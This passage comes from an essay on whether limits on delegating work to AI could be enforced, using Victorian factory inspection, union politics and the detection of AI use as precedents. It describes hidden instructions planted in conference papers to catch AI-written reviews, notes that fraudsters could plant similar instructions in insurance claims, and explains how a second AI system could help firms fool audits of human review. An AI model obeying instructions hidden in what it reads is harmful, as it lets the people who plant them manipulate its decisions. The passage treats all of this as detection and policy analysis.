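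In most of these cases, a union sponsored a rule that protects its own members' work, as the spinners did. Such a union defends the rule reliably because its members benefit from it and will notice a breach and complain. But coverage then depends on union membership. Only about one American worker in ten belongs to a union, and finance and insurance are among the least unionized industries, so claims handlers have no comparable sponsor. Protecting particular professions could therefore leave most delegation unrestricted.

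Some professions have other protectors. According to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026), which reprints the governor's announcement, another new law bars lawyers from delegating core legal work, such as drafting briefs, to AI.

The law on firing is weaker than its popular name, the No Robo Bosses Act, implies. If an employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, a person must check the decision against the underlying data or other evidence, such as a personnel file. But National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* points out that the law does not define "primarily relies." An employer might avoid the check by claiming that a manager merely consulted the system. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a broader bill, which, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, would also have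 covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and protected contractors. The new law takes effect in July 2027, so nobody yet knows how courts will read it.

Unions also disagree about AI itself. *Labor unions nationwide are navigating the explosive growth of AI* (Hsu and Martin, 2026) reports that some want stronger protections for workers, while the building trades already benefit from the boom in data centers. *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (Arria, 2026) describes rank-and-file members pushing back against leaders who embrace the technology. In *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*, Mueller asked Shuler whether she would support a moratorium on data centers, and she said no. An electrician who wires data centers is in the same position as Doepke and Zilibotti's large families, and the AFL-CIO has to represent that electrician as well as the call center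 worker.

Like the spinners, the unions have allies with other motives. The Economic Policy Institute, a labor-oriented research group, published a joint statement to Congress supporting action on AI. It was signed by unions, consumer groups, civil rights organizations and AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI. Such coalitions can last even when their members want different things, as long as one law serves them all. A rule that a person must approve each firing may satisfy all of these groups, but a rule that people must do a minimum share of the work in the insurance industry might divide the consumer groups from the unions.

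### AI company employees and voters

Employees of AI companies are a much smaller group, but they are hard to replace. Some signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about the speed of AI development. Slower development would give governments more time to write rules, but it would not itself limit delegation.

These employees have also influenced their companies' politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had planned to give $25 million to Leading the Future, a political funding network that wants light regulation of AI. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that he backed out after massive pushback from OpenAI's staff, who objected to the network's part in defeating Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI law. Brockman had already given $25 million earlier in the year, so the staff may have halved his total contribution.

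Voters in the November 2026 congressional elections could express a view on AI, but only indirectly on delegation. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that opposition to data centers helped shape important races in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centers. But 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules, as the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes. Keeping out a data center also doesn't prevent a city from delegating work to AI that runs in another state.

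Voters' unease is also shallower than the exit poll suggests. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that in polls before the election, people did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes. In a survey of 2,500 working-class voters commissioned by Working Families Power, a progressive group, 84% supported free training for displaced workers and 79% supported making companies share AI's gains with their workers, according to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*. These policies would compensate people for delegation without limiting it.

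### Who stands to lose from a limit

Firms that sell AI, or save money by using it, are few and rich, so they can organize easily. Shuler said California's laws passed despite "a massive corporate lobbying campaign." In the congressional elections, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, though many were in safe seats. Public First, which favors stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million, and ten of its 17 candidates won. But the AI company Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei back Public First, and NDTV Profit describes both networks as promoters of AI. An AI company might fund a campaign for safety rules on powerful models, but a rule reserving a share of all work for people would reduce its sales.

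Leading the Future also has the easier task. A federal bill must pass both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and escape a veto, so opponents need to block it at only one stage. If a limit became law, the advantage would shift to its supporters, because opponents would usually need 60 Senate votes to repeal it.

Workers who use AI may oppose limits too. *AI at Work, Quantified* reports a Gallup poll in which half of American workers had used AI at work at least a few times in the past year, and most of the users said it made them more productive. A rule that kept final decisions with people would let most of these workers keep their tools, so it would probably meet less resistance than a rule that capped AI's share of the work. But a worker who produces 20% more for the same pay has less reason to defend AI than the employer, who receives the gain.

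Consumers would pay part of the cost of a limit through higher prices, but each would lose only a little, so few would campaign against it. Sometimes consumers want the limit themselves, for example when they call a company and would rather talk to a person.

Businesses would not necessarily all oppose a limit. Some economists have argued that owners of large steam-powered mills stood to gain from the Factory Act of 1833 because their water-powered rivals employed more children. Established insurers with thousands of claims staff might similarly welcome a rule that people do a minimum share of the work, since it would force a new competitor that ran almost entirely on AI to hire people. These insurers would have money to support the limit, but governments would have to judge whether they wanted to protect human judgment or just their market share.

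### When delegation weakens its opponents

The most serious objection to the labor precedent follows from Kulveit and colleagues' point that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people. If delegation reduces that need, supporters of a limit would have the least power when they had the most to defend.

Suppose an insurer earns $120 million a year from claims that 1,000 people handle. A month's strike costs it up to $10 million. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the claims, a month's strike by the remaining 100 handlers costs it up to $1 million. If AI could also handle the remaining claims during a strike, the strike would cost the insurer nothing. Each striker loses a month's pay in all three cases.

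AI could also make governments less dependent on workers for tax revenue. Suppose a country has an output of 100, of which 60 goes to wages taxed at 30% and 40 goes to profits taxed at 15%. It collects 18 from wages and 6 from profits, so workers provide three-quarters of its revenue. Then AI doubles output to 200, but wages fall to 20. The state now collects 6 from wages and 27 from profits. Its revenue has risen from 24 to 33, but workers provide less than a fifth of it. Its ministers now have more reason to worry about a few AI firms moving abroad than about an unhappy workforce.

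The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers need countervailing power as employers deploy AI. But a union's bargaining power depends largely on its ability to strike, so it would have to win lasting rules while a strike still hurts the employer. This time limit is the strongest reason to doubt the labor precedent, because British workers had decades to organize while industry needed more and more workers.

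How quickly strike power disappears depends on the kind of limit. If the law says that a person must approve every rejected claim, the 100 remaining handlers can stop all rejections by walking out, even though AI does nearly all the other work. In Amdahl's law, such a bottleneck limits the overall speedup, but here it also gives the handlers leverage. A rule reserving a minimum share of claims for people would not have this effect if AI could keep settling the other nine-tenths during a strike. Employers would have a strong reason to demand emergency exemptions from an approval rule, and a law that allowed such exemptions would remove the leverage.

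### Votes that do not depend on work

People displaced by AI would lack the leverage that Victorian mill workers had through their labor, but unlike the mill workers, they would be able to vote. Some groups already protect their interests well without being able to strike, and American retirees are the clearest example. They pay relatively little in payroll taxes, but politicians of both parties are reluctant to cut Social Security. About three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those under 25.

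Norway offers some evidence that established voters can keep control of a state that no longer depends on their taxes. It became a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it has stayed one even though oil and gas have since paid for much of its public spending. States that found oil before their citizens could vote have often turned out worse. But Norway still needs its workers, officials and soldiers, so its example covers the loss of only one source of leverage.

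Retirees are also an imperfect model. They defend a monthly payment, which is easy to understand and whose loss is easy to notice. People who lost influence through delegation might also receive generous payments, and vote to keep those while decisions moved to AI. Training and shared gains were popular in the survey of working-class voters, which suggests the same. Voting may therefore be better at securing compensation than at keeping decisions with people, unless voters realize that their payments depend on decisions they no longer control.

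Delegation to AI also threatens people whom factory laws never helped. Managers opposed the Factory Acts on their employers' behalf, and their own hours were not at stake. AI could make a claims director redundant along with the claims staff, and it could take decisions away from judges, doctors and civil servants. These people can influence policy without striking. They sit on boards and professional bodies, advise ministers and draft regulations, and many legislators are lawyers. Their support for limits could outlast the unions', because they are often the last people in an organization to lose their jobs.

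Managers have a narrower interest in limiting delegation than it may seem. A claims director gains by delegating the work of 1,000 handlers to AI and loses only when the owners delegate the director's own job. Such a director would favor a rule requiring a senior manager to sign off on decisions and oppose one requiring the firm to keep the handlers. If managers shaped the law, it might preserve their titles while an AI system made the decisions, leaving their oversight nominal. Shareholders could also overrule managers who resisted delegation for their own sake, and firms that allowed such resistance would be at a competitive disadvantage.

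Officials who enforce a rule have a firmer interest in keeping it. After 1833 the factory inspectors reported to Parliament on how mill owners evaded the law, and they pressed for stricter provisions, several of which Parliament adopted in 1844. Leonard Horner, the best known of them, held the post for more than 25 years. An agency that inspected AI decisions would employ people with similar knowledge and reasons to defend limits on delegation, and they could be heard without a strike or an election.

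## Whether breaches can be seen

Officials can enforce a limit on delegation only if they can tell when a firm has broken it. Labor standards seem a weak precedent here because anyone who walked into a cotton mill could see a child at a machine, whereas an insurance claim that AI rejected looks the same on paper as one that a person rejected.

An inspector who saw a child working in a mill still could not tell whether the owner had broken the law, because that depended on her age and the hours she had worked, and he could see neither. British inspectors struggled with both problems for about twenty years. Parliament eventually solved much of the problem of hours by rewriting the law around an observable proxy, something an inspector can see that stands in for the conduct a rule is about. A limit on delegation to AI would need equally good proxies for human judgment.

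### Inspectors and age certificates

The act of 1802 required magistrates to appoint two visitors a year for the mills in their county. Parliament conceded in the *Factories Act 1833* that magistrates had not done this properly, and that owners had evaded the law partly for that reason. The 1833 act replaced the visitors with four paid inspectors for the whole United Kingdom. The inspectors could enter a textile mill at any hour when it was running, question people under oath and impose fines themselves.

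The factory inspectors were less independent than they might seem. *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* (Cawood, 2020) describes how they paid their own travel costs out of a £1,000 salary and routinely stayed and dined with mill owners. Some of their deputies were worse. One of Leonard Horner's deputies in Lancashire appeared to be pocketing fines, and another had worked under Horner for less than a year when officials found him guilty of taking money.

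The first difficulty was establishing a child's age. England had no general register of births until 1837, so the act relied on a surgeon or physician to certify that a child had the "ordinary strength and appearance" of a child of at least nine. Spartacus Educational's *Factory Inspectors* reprints an 1836 speech in which a member of Parliament said he could name eleven-year-olds whom doctors had certified as thirteen. It also reprints a letter to Horner from a Preston doctor, who wrote that employers and parents rarely told him the truth. He had settled on a minimum height of 4 feet 1 inch for a child of eleven and an inch more for each of the next two years. Children of the same age differ in height by much more than an inch, so his rule must have passed many tall children who were too young and turned away short ones who were old enough.

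In *Inspectors of Factories*, Horner reported finding a girl near Bury who had worked twelve hours a day for more than two years. Her certificate gave her age as thirteen, but her father, who employed her as his assistant, admitted that she was between eleven and twelve. Horner believed the mill's owner did not know. He suspected that the girl had hidden or stayed away during earlier visits, because word spread quickly when an inspector was in the neighborhood. He also found more forged baptism records that quarter than in any earlier one.

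Some owners themselves hid children. In 1850 Horner visited a mill at Earby and saw one of the owners run toward it from his house, but found nothing wrong inside. He then received an anonymous letter saying that the owner had put the underage children in the privies. His colleague went back with a policeman and found thirteen of them there.

Parliament had already used one good proxy for working time in 1833. If a child under the age limit stayed inside the mill's walls for more than nine hours, the owner faced the same penalty as for employing the child that long. The act made exceptions for playgrounds open to public view and schoolrooms that officials could enter. An inspector did not have to prove that the child had worked, but still had to know when the child had arrived.

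### False relays

The limits on teenagers' hours caused more trouble. The law let teenagers work up to twelve hours a day, and later ten, at any time between 5:30 a.m. and 8:30 p.m. Some owners used this fifteen-hour window to run "false relays," splitting each worker's hours into separate spells across the day.

A girl who works from 6 to 9, from 10 to 12, from 1 to 3 and from 5 to 8 has worked ten hours, which is legal. If the owner also keeps her at her machine from 3 to 5, she has worked twelve, which is illegal. An inspector who arrives at 11 in the morning sees the same thing in both cases. At night he can see from the road that the windows are lit and the engine is running, but to learn how long this girl has worked he would have to follow her all day, and she may be one of several hundred workers on different timetables. One inspector complained, in a report quoted in *The Industrial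 Revolution*, that the owners were shuffling their workers about so that a complete set was never in one room at one time.

Mill owners and managers agreed that nobody could police relays. Hansard's *House Of Commons* records that in March 1850 Lord Ashley read the House several of their remarks from Horner's report of 1848. An owner with more than 1,000 workers said that if he could use relays, he could cheat an inspector who lived in the mill. A manager said that his mill could defy twenty inspectors. Horner also had a list of 65 manufacturers and 29 overlookers who thought that no system of supervision could prevent enormous overwork under relays, according to Marx's *Capital*, reproduced by Bibliomania. Horner wanted a stricter law and Ashley was proposing one, so both had reason to choose the strongest remarks, but the owners had no obvious reason to exaggerate how easily they could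 break the law.

Parliament thought it had banned relays in 1844. That year's act counted the hours of every child and teenager from the moment the first of them started work in the morning, so a late starter could not finish later than the rest. The ban seems to have worked at first. *Factory Act Legislation* notes that the normal working day stayed within twelve hours for three years, but attributes this as much to slack trade as to better enforcement, since owners had too few orders to run their mills late.

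Then a local attorney found a flaw in the act's wording, according to The Spectator's *Frustration of the Factory Act* (1850). Magistrates in Bradford and Manchester read the act in opposite ways. In Stockport, a cotton spinner named Eskrigge and three other magistrates, two of them also cotton spinners, acquitted a man who had used a relay plan that Eskrigge had designed. Eskrigge then introduced the plan in his own mill. Horner brought ten prosecutions in seven districts, won the magistrates' support in one case, and gave up prosecuting. By the end of April 1849 he had counted 114 owners using relays in his area.

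The inspectors took a test case to the Court of Exchequer, which ruled against them early in 1850. Baron Parke, one of the judges, said the court strongly suspected that Parliament had meant to ban relays, but that the act did not say so clearly enough to justify punishing anyone.

### Writing the law around the clock

The act of 1850 dealt with the problem by allowing women and teenagers to work only between six in the morning and six in the evening, or between seven and seven in winter, with an hour and a half for meals. The inspector no longer had to know when a worker had started or how many breaks she had taken. If he found her at a machine at half past six on a summer evening, the owner had broken the law. Spartacus Educational's *1850 Factory Act* quotes R. W. Cooke-Taylor, a factory inspector, who described the fixed hours as a compromise proposed by the Home Secretary. Children did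 not get the same fixed day until another act in 1853.

*A History of Factory Legislation*, by Hutchins and Harrison (1911), attributes both acts to the discovery that nobody could enforce a limit on hours without fixing when the working day began and ended. Many workers had wanted an even better proxy, a law requiring owners to stop the engine at a set time. Anyone in the town could have heard a breach. Parliament never adopted this rule, which would have shortened the working day for men too.

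A proxy of this kind also bans harmless conduct. Under the act of 1850, a woman who preferred to start at noon could not keep working until eight at night, although her day would have been short. Parliament accepted that loss to get a rule that an inspector could apply with a watch. A record of prosecutions from The National Archives includes a charge of employing two teenagers and two children after 2 p.m. on a Saturday. Proving that charge required only the time and the workers' ages.

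By the end of the century, inspectors rarely lost in court. Hansard records that in 1894 magistrates dismissed only 75 of 3,220 cases under the Factory Acts, or 2.3%. Part of the improvement must come from inspectors choosing cases they expected to win, and the figures leave out breaches that nobody found. Historians have disagreed about how well prosecution worked in the early years. A. E. Peacock argued in a 1984 article that it succeeded between 1833 and 1855, and Bartrip replied in *Success or failure?* (1985). Such arguments are hard to settle partly because few convictions can mean either that owners obeyed the law or that inspectors missed their breaches.

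### How large the penalty has to be

As in the payoff table, a firm that cares only about money complies with a rule if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from the breach

If a firm gains 100 from a breach and has a 5% chance of getting caught, the penalty has to exceed 2,000 to deter it. If the chance rises to 50%, a penalty just above 200 is enough. A regulator can therefore make up for poor detection with heavy fines, but only as far as courts are willing to impose them.

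Victorian magistrates were not willing to impose heavy fines. The act of 1833 set fines of £1 to £20, allowed lower ones for offenses that were neither willful nor grossly negligent, and permitted only one penalty a day for each type of offense. According to Hutchins and Harrison, magistrates reduced fines so readily that it often paid to overwork children and accept the penalty, and people in the Rochdale district called the usual fine the "sovereign remedy." Marx's *Capital* quotes an inspector's report from the 1850s in which a mill owner said that ten extra minutes a day would earn him £1,000 a year. Even at the maximum fine of £20, inspectors would have had to catch him 50 times a year to cancel the gain.

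The act of 1844 raised the fines and made conviction more likely. It gave the inspectors' deputies the right to enter factories, extended the time for bringing a complaint from 14 days to two months, and required two magistrates instead of one to hear a case. No factory owner, or father, brother or son of one, could be among them. Eskrigge's bench broke that last rule a few years later, but the acquittal stood.

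The condition becomes stricter if inspectors sometimes punish the innocent. A firm that obeys the law then also faces a risk of being fined, so only the difference between the two risks gives it a reason to obey:

(chance of detection − chance of a false accusation) × penalty > gain from the breach

If a breach gains someone 100 and has a 5% chance of being detected, the penalty must exceed 2,000 to deter it. If those who comply also have a 1% chance of being falsely accused, the penalty must exceed 2,500. Mill inspectors seldom faced this problem, because a child found hiding in a privy was clear evidence of a breach. False accusations are a serious problem for anyone trying to detect AI use.

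### Use, signature and judgment

Limits on delegation differ in what an inspector must check. To enforce a ban on AI parole decisions, the inspector has to detect whether AI was used. The same is true of a minimum human share of the work, since the inspector has to count the cases that people handled without AI. A requirement for human sign-off is pointless unless the person who signs also judges the case, so the inspector may need to check both the signature and the judgment.

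The signature is the easiest to check because it leaves a record with a name and a time. It is also the least useful by itself. The surgeon's certificate that Horner found near Bury was similarly of little use by itself, although it was in perfect order.

### Detecting the use of AI

New York City's hiring law shows how poorly outsiders can see AI use when a firm decides for itself whether a rule applies. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to publish the results. In 2024 a team led by researchers at Cornell University, with Data & Society and Consumer Reports, looked at 391 employers and found published audits from 18. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and an employer can decide that its own tool does neither. The city's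 enforcement agency checked 32 companies and found one apparent breach. The state comptroller's auditors, who looked harder at the same companies under the same rule, reported in 2025 that they had found at least 17.

Some scientific conferences forbid reviewers to have AI write their assessments of papers, and they have tried to detect such use more directly. The crudest method is software that guesses from a text's style whether a person wrote it. A detector that OpenAI released in January 2023 caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and the company withdrew it within six months. By the formula above, deterring someone who stands to gain 100 by cheating would require a penalty of about 590 at those rates. That penalty is not absurd, but an honest writer would face an expected fine of about 53.

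Detectors have improved. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells one, classified 21% of about 76,000 reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations as fully AI-generated. The company claims that its detector wrongly flags about one human text in 10,000. The economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested several detectors that year and found that Pangram's made very few errors on longer passages. If people wrote 60,000 of the conference reviews, Pangram's detector would have wrongly flagged about six of them at the claimed rate, and the old OpenAI detector would have wrongly flagged 5,400. The conference allowed reviewers some uses of AI if they disclosed them, so a flagged review was not automatically a breach.

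The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used a trap instead. Some of its reviewers had agreed not to use any AI. The organizers hid an instruction in each paper's file, invisible to human readers, that told any AI system to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of about 170,000, so a review is very unlikely to contain both by chance. They found 795 such reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had accepted the ban. They rejected 497 papers that those reviewers had submitted to the conference. The trap produces almost no false accusations, but it works best the first time, and it misses anyone who notices the phrases and deletes them, so 795 is a minimum.

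These methods depend on text, and most delegated decisions produce very little of it. A detector can analyze a 500-word review, but there is nothing to analyze in a claim marked "rejected." An inspector could still borrow the conference's trap by submitting a test claim with hidden instructions. But insurers have reason to filter out such instructions, since a fraudster could use them to get a claim paid. Even if it worked, the trap would show only that an AI system had read the claim, which would be legal under a sign-off rule.

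Statistical methods can sometimes measure how common a practice is without proving that it occurred in any single case. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University estimated that AI had substantially written or altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences, without identifying the reviews involved. A regulator could use a similar estimate to tell whether an industry as a whole was keeping a minimum human share of the work, but could not fine anyone on that basis.

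### Reviewers who do not review

The best-known evidence of nominal oversight comes from health insurance. In 2023 ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged mismatches between diagnosis and treatment, and a doctor signed the rejections. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 at a time. Cigna said the system was simple matching software rather than AI, that it sped up payment, and that patients had already received the treatment. On ProPublica's figures, the doctors could not have read the files, but an inspector who checked only signatures would have found nothing wrong.

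More time does not guarantee that people will exercise judgment. In an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These doctors followed wrong suggestions even though they were looking at the images themselves. The experiment deliberately included many wrong suggestions, so it doesn't measure how often this happens in a clinic.

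Other reviewers have done better. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault caused the software to show staff wrong risk scores for some calls. Although the staff did not know about the fault, they overrode the software more often when the score was wrong. Unlike many reviewers, they had other information about the family to compare with the score.

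Laws that require oversight seldom distinguish between these situations. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. In his view, such rules can make things worse by shielding a bad system from criticism. Anyone who wants a sign-off rule therefore has to explain how an inspector would distinguish the Cigna doctors from the hotline staff.

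### Proxies for human judgment

Several things that an inspector could check would help, and each leaves a gap.

| What the inspector checks | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of AI use | Which cases an AI system handled, and when | AI outside the logged system, and altered records |
| Cases per reviewer | Too little time for anyone to have judged | Reviewers who wait without reading |
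| Planted test cases | Whether reviewers catch errors | A second AI system that catches errors for them |
| Computing power | AI use on a very large scale | Ordinary office decisions |

Logs have the same weakness as the registers that mill owners had to keep, because the firm under inspection writes them. The early inspectors wanted witnesses whom the owner did not control, and by 1840 they had taken charge of appointing the certifying surgeons. An AI supplier's bills could provide a similar independent check. If an insurer reports that people settled 19,000 of its 20,000 claims without AI, but its supplier billed it for reading 20,000 claim files, the inspector has reason to investigate. But an insurer that runs a freely available model on its own computers receives no such bill, and neither does an employer whose staff consult AI on their phones.

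Of the proxies, caseload comes closest to the fixed legal day. Suppose the law requires at least three minutes of a person's time for each rejected claim. A reviewer with 400 working minutes a day can then sign at most 133 rejections, so an insurer that rejects 10,000 claims a day needs at least 75 reviewers. The insurer already has to record its payroll and number of rejections for other purposes, so an inspector could compare them and would easily have caught Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim.

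Reviewers could still let the three minutes run out without reading anything. But the insurer would already have paid their wages for that time, so it would save nothing by letting them idle. Its gain from the breach, which the penalty has to exceed, would nearly disappear. The rule would also waste time on claims that anyone could judge in thirty seconds, just as the act of 1850 stopped a woman who started at noon from working until eight.

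Planted test cases measure judgment more directly. Suppose an inspector slips ten files with serious errors into each reviewer's queue and passes reviewers who catch at least four. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of errors would fail less than once in 1,000 tests. A reviewer who reads one file in ten and approves the rest would pass about six times in 1,000. Ten files are enough because the two reviewers' catch rates differ so much, and the test leaves nobody time to hide the evidence, as the owner did at Earby.

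Airport security software already inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags to test the staff who watch the screens. The pictures may also help staff pay attention, because people overlook things they rarely see. In laboratory searches that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. But test pictures do not guarantee good screening. According to results leaked in 2015, undercover testers got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts.

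Planted cases have a serious weakness that grows as AI improves. If an AI system can find the planted errors, a firm can run every file through a second system that tells the reviewer which ones to reject. The reviewers would then pass every test without judging any files themselves. An inspector could prevent this only by testing them away from the firm's software, which would show that they can judge files but not that they do so at work.

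Computing power is the least useful of the four. Regulators like using it to track the training of the largest AI models, which takes thousands of specialized chips in buildings that use as much power as a town. Deciding a claim takes very little computing power. If a claim occupies one chip for ten seconds, that chip can settle a million claims in under four months. Regulators also could not tell from a count of chips whether they were drafting letters for people to check or deciding claims alone.

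### What digital records could add

AI may still be easier to inspect than mills were. Horner visited each mill for an hour or two, a few times a year at most, and had to infer what happened between visits. A claims office that works on computers can record when a reviewer opened a file, which pages were on screen, what the AI system recommended and what the reviewer did next. An inspector with access to those records could examine every decision made in a year. A mill that kept such records of each worker could not have hidden the false relay.

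Digital systems also allow experiments. Suppose an inspector secretly reverses the AI system's recommendation in 100 randomly chosen cases out of 10,000, and corrects any resulting mistake before it affects a claimant. Reviewers who follow 98% of ordinary recommendations and 97% of the reversed ones are approving almost regardless of the recommendation, while reviewers who follow only 30% of the reversed ones are judging the cases. The fault at the Pennsylvania hotline was in effect an accidental version of this test. The test measures whether the reviewer changes the outcome, which is the purpose of a sign-off rule, and nobody has to decide how long a judgment should take. But a second AI system could defeat the test by warning the reviewers, just as it could with planted cases.

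AI could also do some of the inspecting, by comparing the reasons that reviewers give for a million decisions with the files and picking out the few hundred that an official should look at. Four inspectors could never have done that. But a firm could also use AI to write reasons that look thoughtful, so each side would be improving its tools against the other. If officials came to accept the audit system's findings without checking them, the inspection would itself be nominal oversight.

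Detecting breaches depends on access. The inspectors' deputies could do little before 1844 because they had no right to enter the rooms where people worked. An inspector without a right to a firm's logs would see an office full of people at screens, which would reveal little about what the firm had delegated to AI. Courts can help by placing the burden of proof on the firm. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard a case from drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that their part was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what those employees knew or were qualified to judge. The drivers did not have to prove what had happened inside the company. Parliament used the same approach in 1833, when it made a child's presence in the mill enough to convict.

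Rival states would be reluctant to share their logs with each other even for civilian systems, and more reluctant for autonomous weapons. Within one country, a legislature can grant access to firms' logs.

Inspectors also depend on people who tell them where to look. Horner's colleague searched the privies at Earby because someone who knew the mill had written a letter. A claims handler who signs 500 rejections an hour knows whether she reads them, and her account is better evidence than any log. A law can protect her if she reports that she doesn't read them. But a firm that has delegated most of its work to AI employs few people who could report a breach.

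## Whether rising wealth will make restraint affordable

Even if inspectors could see every breach, a limit on delegation might cost more than people were willing to pay. One reassuring reply is that societies have accepted costly limits before, once they were rich enough. Many British families in 1830 needed their children's wages, and hardly any do today. If AI makes everyone richer, people might be able to afford to make some decisions themselves.

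A chapter by the economic historian Stanley Engerman in *International Labor Standards*, edited by Basu, Horn and colleagues (2003), supports this reply. In a line that Huberman and Meissner quote, he called labor laws the consequences "of higher national income," because people who earned more came to want different hours and conditions. In *Good for the Goose, Bad for the Gander*, Hall and Leeson argue that richer countries can better afford the jobs and income that stricter standards cost. They cite the economist Alan Krueger's finding that child labor does not disappear from a country until average income reaches about $5,000.

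This reasoning combines two claims, that rising incomes led to labor laws and that growth made those laws easy to comply with. The evidence for the second claim, which is about behavior, is much better.

### Rich and poor adopters before 1914

Huberman and Meissner's dates for five labor laws do not show that richer countries passed them first, the pattern we would expect if income had brought about the laws. Bulgaria, Italy, Portugal, Russia and Spain were among the poorest countries in their sample, and each had several of the laws. Canada was relatively wealthy but lagged behind Europe, and ended up with about as much regulation as Mexico had after its revolution. Britain set a minimum working age of 12 only in 1901, long after Germany, which was poorer.

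A statistical test on the five laws could not rule out a rank correlation of zero with income. But with 17 countries, a correlation has to be nearly 0.5 before the usual test can distinguish it from chance, so the test could have missed a moderate link. Poor countries could also pass a law without paying to enforce it. Italy, for example, had labor laws but very few factory inspectors.

Income and voter turnout both helped to predict which countries copied the more expensive laws, so wealth may matter more for requiring that humans do a minimum share of the work than for a cheap ban.

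### What reduced child labor in America

About 16% of American children aged 10 to 13 were working in 1880, and about 3% in 1930. States passed child labor laws at different times over this period. Twenty-four states had a minimum age for manufacturing work by 1900, and 17 more had one by 1910, according to Whaples's online history of American working hours.

The economist Carolyn Moehling used the censuses of 1880, 1900 and 1910 to test whether state minimum-age laws caused the fall in child labor. States that passed these laws differed in other ways from states that did not, so she also compared children of different ages. A minimum age of 14 barred 13-year-olds from factory work but not 14-year-olds, so an effective law should have reduced work more among the younger children.

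Suppose that in states that adopted an age limit covering 13-year-olds but not 14-year-olds, the share of 13-year-olds at work fell by 5 points and the share of 14-year-olds by 4. The law seems to have caused the extra one-point fall. But if the fall among 13-year-olds was also one point larger in states without the limit, the law had no effect. Moehling found that the laws had relatively little effect and concluded that they "contributed little to the long run decline in child labor." Historians usually attribute the decline to rising wages, new machinery, a growing demand for educated workers and a larger supply of adult immigrants.

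The economist Kaushik Basu argues that Moehling's result shows how badly states enforced their child labor laws, not that such laws cannot work. States that registered births, which let inspectors check children's ages, had less underage work between 1910 and 1930 than states that did not. Marco Manacorda found that the laws reduced work among underage children between 1910 and 1920, a decade that Moehling's data do not cover.

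Giving poor families money did not always reduce child labor either. Between 1910 and 1920, forty states began to pay pensions to poor mothers, partly to keep their children out of work. Child labor fell no faster in the states and counties with more generous pensions, perhaps because even those pensions were small and reached few families.

### Family income in Vietnam

In Vietnam, output per person grew by 6–7% a year between 1993 and 1997, and child labor fell by 28%. In *Does Child Labor Decline with Improving Economic Status?*, Edmonds (2003) followed 3,347 households with children aged 6 to 15 that took part in the same national survey in 1993 and 1998. He counted children as working if in the past week they had worked in agriculture, in a family business or for pay outside the home. Most working children worked in agriculture.

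Edmonds first plotted how the chance that a child worked varied with the family's spending per person in 1993. The curve was flat below about $65 a year, the cost of enough food, and fell above that, most steeply around the official poverty line of about $106. He then used the curve to predict child labor in 1998 from the rise in each family's spending. The prediction would match what happened if families had only moved along the curve, but would fall short if schools, prices or attitudes had changed for everyone.

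Higher spending accounted for 59% of the overall fall in child labor. Among families that left poverty, the share of children working fell by about 13 percentage points, and higher spending predicted 80% of that fall. Among families already above the poverty line in 1993, it predicted less than half of the fall.

Edmonds warns that these are not causal estimates, since a child's earnings add to the family's spending. But among families near the poverty line, the fall in child labor was concentrated in those whose spending had risen, which makes a coincidence less likely. *Does Globalization Increase Child Labor?*, a separate study of the same period by Edmonds and Pavcnik, found that higher rice prices could explain almost half of the decline. The two figures overlap, because higher rice prices were one way farming families became richer.

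Vietnam was far poorer than Krueger's $5,000 threshold when child labor fell there, so a country need not reach that income first. The study supports the optimists' view that behavior changes as people grow richer, but it also suggests why the precedent may not carry over to AI. These parents changed their behavior because, once they could feed their families, they no longer wanted their children to work as much, not because they could now bear the hardship of obeying a ban. An insurer that grows richer still prefers the cheaper way to settle a claim.

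### 130 years of shorter hours

Working hours are a better precedent, because employers kept wanting long days however rich they became. Huberman and Minns (2007), in *The times they are not changin'*, assembled figures for 11 European countries, the United States, Canada and Australia from 1870 to 2000. The early data come from surveys of workplaces that the US Department of Labor compiled in 1900, and Huberman (2004), in *Working Hours of the World Unite?*, had already turned them into yearly totals. These are average hours per worker per year, with each country counted equally:

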